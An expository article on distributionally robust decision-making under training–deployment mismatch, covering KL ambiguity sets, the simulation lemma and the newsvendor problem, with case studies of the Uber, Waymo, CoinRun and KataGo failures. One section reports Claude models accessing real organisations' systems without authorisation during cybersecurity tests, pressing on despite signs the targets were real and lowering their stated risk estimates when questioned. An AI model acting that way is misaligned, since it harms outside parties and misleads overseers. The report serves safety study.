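# Distributionally robust decision-making for agents whose training and deployment environments differ

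## How an agent's training conditions can differ from where it is used

Distributionally robust decision-making methods choose actions when the assumed probabilities of their outcomes may be wrong. An agent (a robot or program that makes decisions) usually learns in one environment and then works in another, very often a simulator followed by the physical world. Ordinary training picks the behaviour that does best in the training environment, whereas distributionally robust methods pick the behaviour with the best worst-case result across all environments within a stated distance of the training one. They are useful because an agent can do very well where it trained and very badly in a place that differs only slightly.

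### A delivery robot and some vocabulary

Suppose a delivery robot must get a parcel across a river. It can take a narrow bridge, where it has a 1% chance of crashing, or a detour that always adds 3 minutes. We treat a crash as equivalent to a 100-minute delay.

Researchers usually describe such problems as Markov decision processes, and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) gives the standard definitions. A state is the situation the agent is in, such as the robot standing at the near end of the bridge, and an action is something it can do there. The transition model gives the probabilities of the next state, given the current state and action. If the robot crosses, for example, it has a 99% chance of reaching the far bank and a 1% chance of being wrecked. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action in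 each state. Each step brings a loss, and the agent aims to keep the expected total small. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents improve a policy from feedback on their actions, usually maximises rewards instead, which is equivalent because a loss is a reward with its sign reversed. A policy's value is the expected total reward from following it. For tasks with no fixed end, researchers multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. The agent then in effect plans about 1/(1−γ) steps ahead, a number called the effective horizon, which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

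The robot is not given the true transition model, so it has to estimate one. The simplest method in Chi and colleagues' tutorial is to try every action in every state a number of times, count how often each next state follows, and compute the best policy as if those frequencies were the true probabilities. An agent's nominal model (some papers write "trained model") is the transition model it learned or received in training. Its deployment environment is the real conditions in which it then acts.

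To put a number on how far apart two models are, much of the field uses the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same outcomes x,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and is zero only when p and q are equal. Suppose a coin is fair under the agent's model q but lands heads 90% of the time under the real distribution p. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If the real coin lands heads 51% of the time, the divergence is 0.0002. The divergence also depends on the order of p and q, and swapping them in the 90% case gives 0.51 rather than 0.37. If q assigns zero probability to an outcome that can occur under p, the divergence is infinite. So if a robot's nominal model includes no crashes, the divergence is infinite for every environment in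 which the bridge is dangerous.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) measures how far a whole simulator is from reality by averaging the divergence from the true next-state probabilities to the simulated ones over the states and actions that a policy visits. By this measure, the same simulator can be much closer to reality for a cautious policy than for a reckless one.

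### What can change

Roboticists call the move from simulator to reality "sim-to-real". In *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025) define the sim-to-real gap as a policy's performance in the simulator minus its performance in reality, on the same measure. The gap measures how much performance drops but doesn't identify the cause, which can be quite different from case to case.

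The dynamics may change, so that the same action in the same state leads to different next states, or to the same ones with different probabilities, as when there is ice on the bridge. Da and colleagues point to a very common cause: most simulators make an action take effect at once, while real mechanical parts respond with a delay. Movement alone does not change the dynamics. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule. The agent constantly faces new scenes, but the dynamics shift only when somebody replaces the rule, say with two-cell moves.

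An agent's observations may change while the world stays the same. A simulator often gives the agent the complete state, while real sensors give only a noisy part of it. Wibowo and colleagues describe a robot that starts on the left 70% of the time, with a camera that shows the true side. Later, the robot starts on the left only 30% of the time, and the camera image is mirrored. The camera shows the robot on the left 70% of the time in both conditions, so anyone watching only the camera feed would notice nothing wrong until the robot moved.

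The loss may change too. Da and colleagues note that designers tend to base a reward function on the simulator, and so leave out situations that occur only outside it. For example, if the robot's parcels turn out to be glass, the loss from a crash is no longer 100.

Differences in starting conditions are easy to overlook, and the size of a mismatch is a poor guide to the harm it does. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained simulated creatures whose joints began every episode in almost the same position, then started them from a wider range of positions with the physics unchanged. A two-legged walker trained on the narrow range scored 199, against 1,793 for walkers trained on the wider range. A simulated "half-cheetah" lost nothing, scoring 2,118 after narrow training and 2,002 after matched training, even though its test starts covered the full travel of its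 joints and the walker's covered only half. Reda and colleagues attribute this to the cheetah's build, which settles into much the same posture wherever it starts.

Wibowo and colleagues also include changes to the system that runs the policy, since lower numerical precision or different hardware can alter the resulting action. None of the studies they selected tested either this kind of change or a change in observations, and they argue that success against one kind of change does not establish success against another. A robust method that prepares an agent only for a set of different transition models does not cover a change in observations, such as a mirrored camera, however large that set is.

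### How a small mismatch becomes a large failure

The most general mechanism is accumulation over time. Its standard statement is the simulation lemma, which Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out and then sharpen. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest error in the modelled reward, and let ε_T be the largest error in the modelled next-state probabilities, adding up the absolute differences over all next states. Then for any policy, the value V in one environment and the value V̂ in the other satisfy

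$$|V-\hat V|\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For a task of exactly H steps without discounting, the right-hand side becomes ε_R·H + ε_T·H(H−1)/4. The reward term grows linearly with H because a reward error affects only the step where it occurs, while the transition term grows quadratically because a transition error puts the agent in the wrong state for all the remaining steps. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also concludes that transition errors are the main concern.

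If the model is right about rewards but puts 1% of the probability in the wrong place at each step (ε_T = 0.02), the standard bound allows an error of 0.45 out of a possible 10 over 10 steps, and 49.5 out of 100 over 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps it allows 4,995, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1,000. The bound grows this large because the standard proof counts a new 1% of the total probability as misplaced at every step, so the sum eventually exceeds 100%. Lobel and Parr apply the 1% only to probability that has not already been misplaced, and their bound is 36.6 for 100 steps and 900 for 1,000.

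No better bound is possible, because the following example reaches it. In the model, the agent stays forever in a good state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In reality, it has a 1% chance at each step of slipping into a state that gives no reward and has no exit. Over 100 steps, the model predicts a total reward of 100, but the agent's expected total is 63.4. A policy trained to be optimal in the wrong model can fall short of the truly optimal policy by up to twice the bound, because the model may overestimate the return of the first and underestimate the return of the second.

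Errors can also accumulate when the environment has not changed. In imitation learning, an agent copies an expert's recorded demonstrations. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes how small errors carry a robot into states the expert rarely visited, where it has nothing to copy and makes further errors. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) found that with discrete actions, such as chess moves, the error grows at worst polynomially with the number of steps. With continuous actions, such as steering angles, it can grow exponentially for any smooth, deterministic imitator, even in systems where disturbances die away on their own. This does not contradict the simulation lemma, which measures error by differences in probability. Two deterministic policies whose steering angles always differ slightly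 never choose the same action, so by that measure they are as different as two policies can be, and the lemma gives no useful bound. Exponential growth can sometimes be avoided. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations prevent it, and more complex policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, did better in the paper's simulations. If the system itself is unstable, however, no method that learns from the demonstrations alone can avoid it in general.

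Optimisation adds a further error, unrelated to time, because a decision-maker who picks the option with the best estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too good. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even when every estimate is unbiased. Its example, reproduced on the wiki page *Optimizer's curse*, has three options with a true value of zero and independent estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, which is therefore the expected disappointment. The effect shrinks as the options' true values move apart, though more slowly than the paper first reported. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives an expected disappointment of 0.54, rather than 0.22, when the true values are one unit apart, and a 73% chance of picking the best option.

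Reinforcement learning repeats this selection at every state. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which an agent can stop and receive a reward of 0, or continue to a state with many actions, each with a very noisy reward that averages −0.1. Continuing is a mistake, but after a few trials some of those actions will appear by luck to have a positive average reward, and the agent may continue because of them.

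High average accuracy in the model does not prevent this, because the optimiser determines where the model gets used. Dann and colleagues point out that a simulator can be right 99% of the time and wrong on one crucial transition, which a policy can then learn to visit repeatedly. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate and well calibrated on data from randomised treatments. The treatment that looks best under this model has a predicted outcome close to the best achievable, but its real outcome is zero.

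*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two transition models as exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. It proves that when the agent may choose among all small variations of some policy, every pair of models is exploitable, except pairs that agree on every ranking or include a model under which all policies are equally good. This remains true if the agent chooses only among nearly optimal policies. The result establishes that a reversed pair of policies exists, but not that the reversal is large or that training will lead the agent to it. The paper also works out how long a horizon is safe if one tolerates reversals up to a given size. With rewards between 0 and 1, a model that misplaces 1% of the probability, and a tolerance of one unit of reward, the safe effective horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires a model a hundred times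 more accurate.

A model has to be "perfect in exactly the right places", as the lecture post *Reticulating Splines* puts it, and engineers usually cannot tell in advance which places those are. The post reports a comparison in autonomous driving in which a crude motion model did as well as a detailed one. It also notes that two systems can behave almost identically on their own but completely differently once a controller reacts to their output.

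Finally, some mistakes cannot be undone. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards, while most learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. In their "Heaven or Hell" example, one action leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. It cannot try both, and planning for the worst case would not help, since without further information both actions have the same worst case. Plaut and colleagues therefore let the agent ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. Robust methods also need outside information, which they get from the nominal model and a judgement about how wrong that model can be.

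### Chance, ignorance and three objectives

The 1% crash risk on the bridge involves two kinds of uncertainty. The first, called aleatoric, is chance. Even with a perfect model, nobody can tell whether a particular crossing will end in a crash. The second, called epistemic, is not knowing whether 1% is the right number. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) compares epistemic uncertainty to the position of a player who must choose among several roulette wheels without knowing how any of them works. Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model in use. A coin toss counts as chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the result better than chance.

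More data reduces ignorance, though slowly for rare events. If the real crash rate were 3%, a hundred trial crossings would still produce at most one crash about one time in five. But training data reduces ignorance only about the training environment. After a million dry crossings, we would know the dry crash rate almost perfectly, but the icy crash rate would still be unknown.

Researchers model this uncertainty in more than one way. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) defines an uncertain Markov decision process as one with a set of possible transition models that must include the true one. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead treats the unknown probabilities as random quantities and weights the unfavorable ones according to the agent's attitude to risk.

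The agent's objective is a separate choice. L(π, p) is the expected loss of policy π in environment p, and p̄ is the nominal model. The average-case objective is to minimise L(π, p̄), or the average of L(π, p) under one fixed mixture of models. In domain randomisation, a popular version of the mixture approach in robotics, engineers train a policy across many randomly varied simulators and optimise the average result. They need a distribution from which to draw the simulators, and *Reticulating Splines* asks what the right distribution of friction coefficients would even be.

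The worst-case objective does without that distribution. It needs an ambiguity set, the set of environments against which the agent is to have protection, and usually this contains every environment within a distance η of the nominal model. The number η is the ambiguity radius. With KL divergence as the distance, the problem is

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{p\,:\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\bar p)\,\le\,\eta}\;L(\pi,p).$$

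Solving problems of this form, for any set of probability distributions, is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). When η = 0, the set contains only the nominal model, so the problem reduces to the average-case problem under that model.

Regret is the loss of a decision minus the loss of the best decision for the true environment. Minimising the largest regret may lead to a different choice than minimising the largest loss. Suppose option A loses 0 in dry weather and 10 in rain, while option B loses 8 in dry weather and 9 in rain. The worst-case objective selects B, because its largest loss is 9 and A's is 10. Minimising the largest regret selects A, because A's regret is at most 1 and B's is 8 in dry weather. Papers also differ in what they compare the agent with. Plaut and colleagues use the mentor's result from the same starting state. Some other definitions compare only from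 the state the agent has already reached, so an agent that has entered Hell has no regret from then on, because nothing it could do there would be better.

Under the nominal model, crossing the bridge has an expected loss of 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the detour has a loss of 3, so the robot minimizes its average loss by taking the bridge. If the model is right, the detour has a regret of 2. The calculation is the same whether the 1% estimate comes from a million crossings or from one dry afternoon. If the estimate is wrong, the bridge is still the better choice as long as the true probability is below 3%. The designer chooses how large an error to guard against by setting the ambiguity radius.

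## Incidents and demonstrations of agents failing outside their training conditions

A larger ambiguity radius protects an agent only if the larger set contains the real environment. We can roughly check this using investigations of real failures, which record what the designers assumed and the conditions the system encountered. Few of these systems had a single explicit nominal model, so one has to reconstruct it from their design rules and training conditions.

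### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a timeline of the crash to a tenth of a second.

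The car's software predicted an object's path from its type and previous positions. For example, it predicted that a vehicle would follow its lane, and it treated anything it could not identify as stationary. It did not assume that pedestrians away from a crosswalk intended to cross the road. It could still infer from their movement that they were crossing, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

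Uber's software never classified this woman as a pedestrian. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. Over the next three seconds the software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, switched between the two several times, and then labelled her a bicycle for a while. Each change of label made it discard her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the neighbouring lane. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, by which time avoiding her required harder braking than Uber's settings allowed. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking because it worried about false alarms. The car was doing 39 mph when it hit her.

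The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The mismatch is why a human had to intervene, but it is not the official cause of the death.

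The software was wrong about what the object was and how such an object could move. No ambiguity set based on KL divergence would have helped with the second error, because the software gave an object it assumed was stationary zero probability of moving into the car's lane. A set based on physical limits, such as one in which anything near the road may move in any direction at walking speed, could have contained the pedestrian's path. But a car that planned for the worst case in that set would brake for many harmless objects, and Uber was trying to reduce false alarms.

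Pedestrians crossing between junctions were not rare, either. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators reported encountering such pedestrians and said their training covered this. After the crash, Uber changed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere and to keep an object's past positions when its label changed. In distributionally robust terms, these changes corrected the nominal model but did not change the radius of the ambiguity set around it.

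### Dark traffic lights across a third of San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its driverless taxis are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

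According to Waymo's filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (2026), the first traffic signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation began to far exceed the usual number, the remote staff fell behind, and some cars sat at junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and over 96% of the total ended with the car driving on by itself.

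Most of the harm came from where the cars had stopped. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported, in its account of a March 2026 city hearing, that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software.

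The system failed because it assumed that only a few cars would need help at once, so help would arrive promptly. The cars' model of a dark junction was good enough. A set of environments drawn around one car's model cannot capture this failure. As a simplified example, suppose each of 800 cars asks for help 1% of the time. If the requests are independent, about 8 cars are waiting at any moment, and 30 would be extraordinary. Now suppose instead that all 800 ask together 1% of the time and none ask otherwise. Each car still asks 1% of the time, so the KL divergence between the two single-car models is zero, yet the queue can now reach 800. To include the blackout, the set would have to describe the cars and the remote staff as one system.

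The loss function was also wrong. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was small, on the assumption that a waiting car is safe. A worst-case planner built on the same assumption would also have waited, perhaps for longer, because more uncertainty about the junction makes waiting look even better.

Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional outage, so cars no longer need to request help at each dark signal (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued instead that the government should make sure operators have backup remote staff for catastrophes (Cyprus Mail, 2026, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*).

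A later Waymo failure looks more like a case for worst-case planning. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove at reduced speed into a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in Texas. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's recall letter covers 3,791 of the company's driving systems. According to recall documents quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), a car that detects a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road "may slow but not stop".

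Here the software had already identified the danger as possible, so an ambiguity set around its model could have included the real flood. Slowing down is a reasonable compromise on average because most puddles are shallow, but it does little good in deep water. A planner that gave deep water more weight would be more likely to stop. Whether it did would depend on the loss it assigned to standing still on a fast road, where another car might hit it.

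### Real systems mistaken for simulated ones

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude language models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were asked to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional scenario. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth incident and revised the explanation. Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue the task.

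The evidence is strongest for one model, Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion in its written reasoning at about 1% of its steps. The researchers then replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model wrote more often that they might be, but it carried on about as often as before. An explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet made it abandon its plan, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

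Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company had agreed to take part. In replays, it acted against the target 69% of the time. This fell to 23% when the researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when they added an explicit prohibition from the operator.

In both cases the main problem was that the models were wrong about hidden facts that determined how bad the consequences would be, namely whether the machines were real and whether the owner had consented. The dynamics were less of a problem, since the models predicted the effects of their commands fairly well. An ambiguity set can cover a hidden fact if the agent assigns some probability to the unfavorable possibility. In one follow-up exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. An ambiguity set with a radius of 0.14 nats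 around that estimate includes probabilities up to about 20%, and a robust agent would have planned for the 20%. Mythos 5 instead lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2% when the researchers asked why it was proceeding in spite of the 5%.

Still, assigning a higher probability to the situation being real might not have changed the model's behavior much, given what it did when the signs were stronger. Robust planning multiplies a pessimistic probability by a loss. If the model's learned objective gives little weight to harm outside the task, the product stays small until the probability is close to certainty.

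Anthropic could not find a single root cause. It suspects that training contributed, because many of its training environments are simulations, and a model that has mostly seen simulations may assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. More varied training helped. Anthropic compared the released Mythos 5 with a version trained from the same intermediate stage on more environments that teach appropriate boundaries, including impossible tasks where the only rewarded behaviour is to stop. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, the released model averaged 4.1 for biased reasoning and the other version averaged 2.8.

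### An agent that learned the wrong goal

The advantage of laboratory demonstrations over accidents is that the experimenter knows exactly what changed. CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. They then moved the coin to random places.

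The agents dodged enemies as well as they had in training and ran to the right-hand end, but often missed the coin on the way. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. During training, "get the coin" and "run to the right" had produced the same behaviour, so both goals earned the same reward.

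Only the layout of the levels changed between training and testing. The game's physics and reward stayed the same, so robustness to wrong dynamics does not address the problem. Suppose a designer trains the agent against the worst case over thousands of transition models, with stronger gravity, faster enemies and slippery floors, but leaves the coin at the right-hand end in all of them. Running to the right collects the coin in every model, so an agent that has learned to run right can score as well in the worst case as one that has learned to collect the coin.

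Whether an ambiguity set includes different coin positions depends on how the designer defines it. If the coin is always at the end in training, a set based on KL divergence excludes every other position, however large the radius. If 2% of the training levels have randomly placed coins, an environment where every coin is randomly placed is only about 3.9 nats away (the logarithm of 50).

Even without a worst-case objective, a little variety in training can greatly reduce failures in new environments. Langosco and colleagues found that agents missed the coin less often as the share of levels with random coins rose. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and the resulting agent could handle coins anywhere in the level. The training environments did not have to include the test environment, as long as they varied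 enough that running to the right sometimes failed.

*CoinRun* (2023) tried another approach, an algorithm called ACE that keeps learning after the coin has moved. ACE received no information about rewards in the changed levels but still learned to go for the coin. Such an agent uses the new environment as evidence about what its goal should have been, whereas a robust policy has to be ready for the change in advance.

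### Go programs and opponents unlike themselves

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, and it learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang and colleagues trained opponents solely to beat it. These opponents won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though they were not strong players in general. Their best-known strategy was to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late. Human experts learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help.

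The rules of Go were the same as in training, but the opponent was different. A player's opponent is part of its environment because the opponent's move determines the next position. KataGo's nominal model was in effect an opponent like itself. If that opponent would play a certain move once in a thousand times and the real opponent always plays it, the divergence at that move is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. An uncertainty set large enough to allow this divergence at every turn contains opponents who play almost anything.

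A bigger set would not have fully solved the problem either. Go programs already look ahead for strong replies, which is a form of planning against a hostile environment. KataGo failed because it evaluated the ring-shaped positions incorrectly, and searching for the worst outcome does not help a program that rates that outcome as safe.

Later attempts at defence had limited success. Tom Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three: training on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood new attackers trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, so training on examples of this kind of danger did not protect the programs against new versions of it.

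### Drawing conclusions from cases

A good investigation can trace, step by step, how a mismatch between training and deployment led to harm. The explanation may still change with further work, as Anthropic's did within about six weeks, and accounts of the same event can disagree on basic facts. For instance, the San Francisco transportation authority reported more than 1,500 stalled taxis, while Waymo counted only 829 taxis in the area. The larger figure probably counts each stop as a separate car.

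Failure rates are much harder to get, because a rate needs a count of the occasions when the system could have failed. Uber's 50,000 trips along the Tempe route do not provide that count, because human operators were there to step in. Anthropic found four incidents in roughly 481 million records of model activity, but the search deliberately included much material unrelated to cybersecurity tests. When Anthropic recreated the situation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic warns against reading these as rates for ordinary use, because the program running the test was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The test also cannot fully reproduce the original mismatch, because a model that concludes it is in a simulation is now correct.

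Sometimes there is evidence on whether a different design would have prevented an accident. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018, the car started braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the woman. That software differed from the original in several ways, so the result does not isolate the effect of better path prediction. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard model of the same Volvo and a motorised dummy. The factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off on its own car to avoid radar interference, either avoided the dummy or greatly reduced the speed of impact.

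No comparable test of a distributionally robust policy exists for any of these incidents. A fair one would be difficult to run now, because anyone who knows what happened can choose an ambiguity set that includes it. The designer would have to fix the set without knowing about the accident, and the test would also have to include ordinary days to measure how often a car using the robust policy stopped unnecessarily.

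## Mathematical guarantees for a single decision

Once a designer has fixed an ambiguity set, it is possible to prove how badly a decision can do, on average, in any environment in that set. The proofs are simplest when the agent decides once, an outcome follows and the problem ends. (Problems with many steps need extra assumptions about how the environment may vary from step to step.) Let ℓ(x, z) be the loss from decision x when the outcome is z. The distributionally robust problem is then

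$$\min_{x}\;\max_{p\in\mathcal P}\;\mathbb E_p[\ell(x,z)],$$

where 𝒫 is the ambiguity set and E_p is the average over outcomes that follow the distribution p.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes this as a blend of two older approaches, with DRO covering the cases between them. If 𝒫 contains only the nominal distribution, the problem is ordinary average-case planning. If 𝒫 contains every distribution over the possible outcomes, the maximum puts all the probability on the worst outcome, and the problem becomes robust optimisation, which ignores probabilities. The delivery robot would then take the detour even if the chance of a crash on the bridge were one in a billion.

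### Scarf's newspaper seller

The idea goes back to Herbert Scarf's *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (1958), about how much of an item to buy before knowing the demand for it. The standard illustration is a newspaper seller whose unsold papers are worthless. Let r be the profit on a sold paper as a fraction of its price. A seller who knows the distribution of demand should order the quantity that demand stays below with probability r. Scarf assumed that the seller knows only the mean m and the standard deviation σ. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, restate his solution. The order with the best worst-case profit is

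$$q=m+\frac{\sigma}{2}\cdot\frac{2r-1}{\sqrt{r(1-r)}}$$

if r is above σ²/(m²+σ²), and zero if r is below it.

Suppose papers cost 2 and sell for 10, so r = 0.8, and demand has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The robust order is 57.5. In the worst distribution for that order, demand takes only two values, 45 with 80% probability and 70 with 20% probability. Critics object that no real demand looks like this, and that a seller who prepares for it may do badly under more likely distributions.

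Das and colleagues reply that only the order matters in practice, not the worst-case distribution. In this example the order is sensible, since the best order for normally distributed demand with the same mean and standard deviation is 58.4. The two orders diverge when running out is very costly. At r = 0.99, the robust order is 99 and the normal one is 73. Das and colleagues show that Scarf's orders are exactly those of an ordinary seller who assumes one particular smooth demand distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite. In their simulations with high r, mixing a little heavy-tailed demand into a standard distribution was enough for the robust order to outperform the order optimal for the standard distribution alone.

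### The worst case within a KL ball

Unlike Scarf's set, a set based on KL divergence has a radius. Its worst case also has a convenient formula. For a fixed decision, let ℓ be the loss, which depends on the outcome. The worst case is the largest E_p[ℓ] over all distributions p whose divergence from the nominal distribution p̄ is at most the radius η. Searching for it directly would mean varying the probability of every outcome, but a short argument reduces the problem to a search over one number, α.

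Take any α > 0 and tilt the nominal distribution towards bad outcomes. To do this, multiply each probability by e^{ℓ/α} and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$p_\alpha(z)=\frac{\bar p(z)\,e^{\ell(z)/\alpha}}{\mathbb E_{\bar p}[e^{\ell/\alpha}]}.$$

A large α barely changes the distribution and a small α changes it drastically. Putting p_α into the definition of KL divergence and rearranging gives, for every p with a finite divergence from p̄,

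$$\mathbb E_p[\ell]=\alpha\ln\mathbb E_{\bar p}[e^{\ell/\alpha}]+\alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\bar p)-\alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_\alpha).$$

For any p in the ambiguity set, the second term is at most αη. The third term only ever lowers the total, because a divergence is never negative. Dropping it leaves

$$\mathbb E_p[\ell]\le\alpha\ln\mathbb E_{\bar p}[e^{\ell/\alpha}]+\alpha\eta,$$

which holds for every p in the set and every α.

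The bound is exact if p is the tilted distribution p_α and its divergence from p̄ is exactly η. As α falls, that divergence grows smoothly from zero, so it passes through η at some point unless η is very large. At that α, a member of the set reaches the bound. No other α can give a lower bound, since every one of them has to stay above that member's expected loss. Therefore

$$\max_{p:\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\|\bar p)\le\eta}\mathbb E_p[\ell]=\min_{\alpha\ge 0}\Big\{\alpha\ln\mathbb E_{\bar p}[e^{\ell/\alpha}]+\alpha\eta\Big\}.$$

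If η is large enough for the set to include a distribution with all its probability on the worst outcome, the minimum is at α = 0. The expression's value there is defined as its limit as α approaches 0, which is the largest loss possible under p̄.

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give a similar formula for a family of divergences. They also note that the KL version requires the average of e^{ℓ/α} to be finite. If very large losses are too common under the nominal distribution, this average is infinite for every α, and so is the worst-case loss at any positive radius.

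For the bridge, the loss is 100 with a nominal probability of 1% and otherwise 0, so the formula becomes

$$\min_{\alpha\ge0}\{\alpha\ln(0.99+0.01\,e^{100/\alpha})+\alpha\eta\}.$$

At η = 0.1 nats the minimum is 8.05, reached at α ≈ 46, which corresponds to a worst-case crash probability of 8.05%, up from 1%. The detour loses 3 minutes in every environment in the set, so it is the robust choice. The worst-case crash probability reaches the break-even value of 3% at η ≈ 0.013, and below that radius the robot should still take the bridge.

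The same radius affects common and rare events very differently. At 0.1 nats, a fair coin's probability of heads can rise to 72%. The probability of a one-in-a-million crash can rise to 1.2%, an increase by a factor of about 12,000. An event with a nominal probability of zero stays at zero.

### What different sets can contain

That last property is a serious weakness when the model is built from a record of past outcomes, because the model gives probability zero to anything that has not yet happened. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, point out that the problem is worse for continuous quantities. If three recorded crossings took 4.1, 4.7 and 5.2 minutes, a KL ball around the record contains only distributions over those three times. The true distribution is spread over a continuous range, so it is never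 in the ball.

Some related distances allow distributions that give probability to outcomes not yet observed. Swapping the two arguments of the KL divergence does this, though every distribution in the resulting set must give some probability to each outcome that has already occurred. Total variation, the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any event, also allows new outcomes, but Kuhn and colleagues note that most work on it uses a restricted set that leaves them out.

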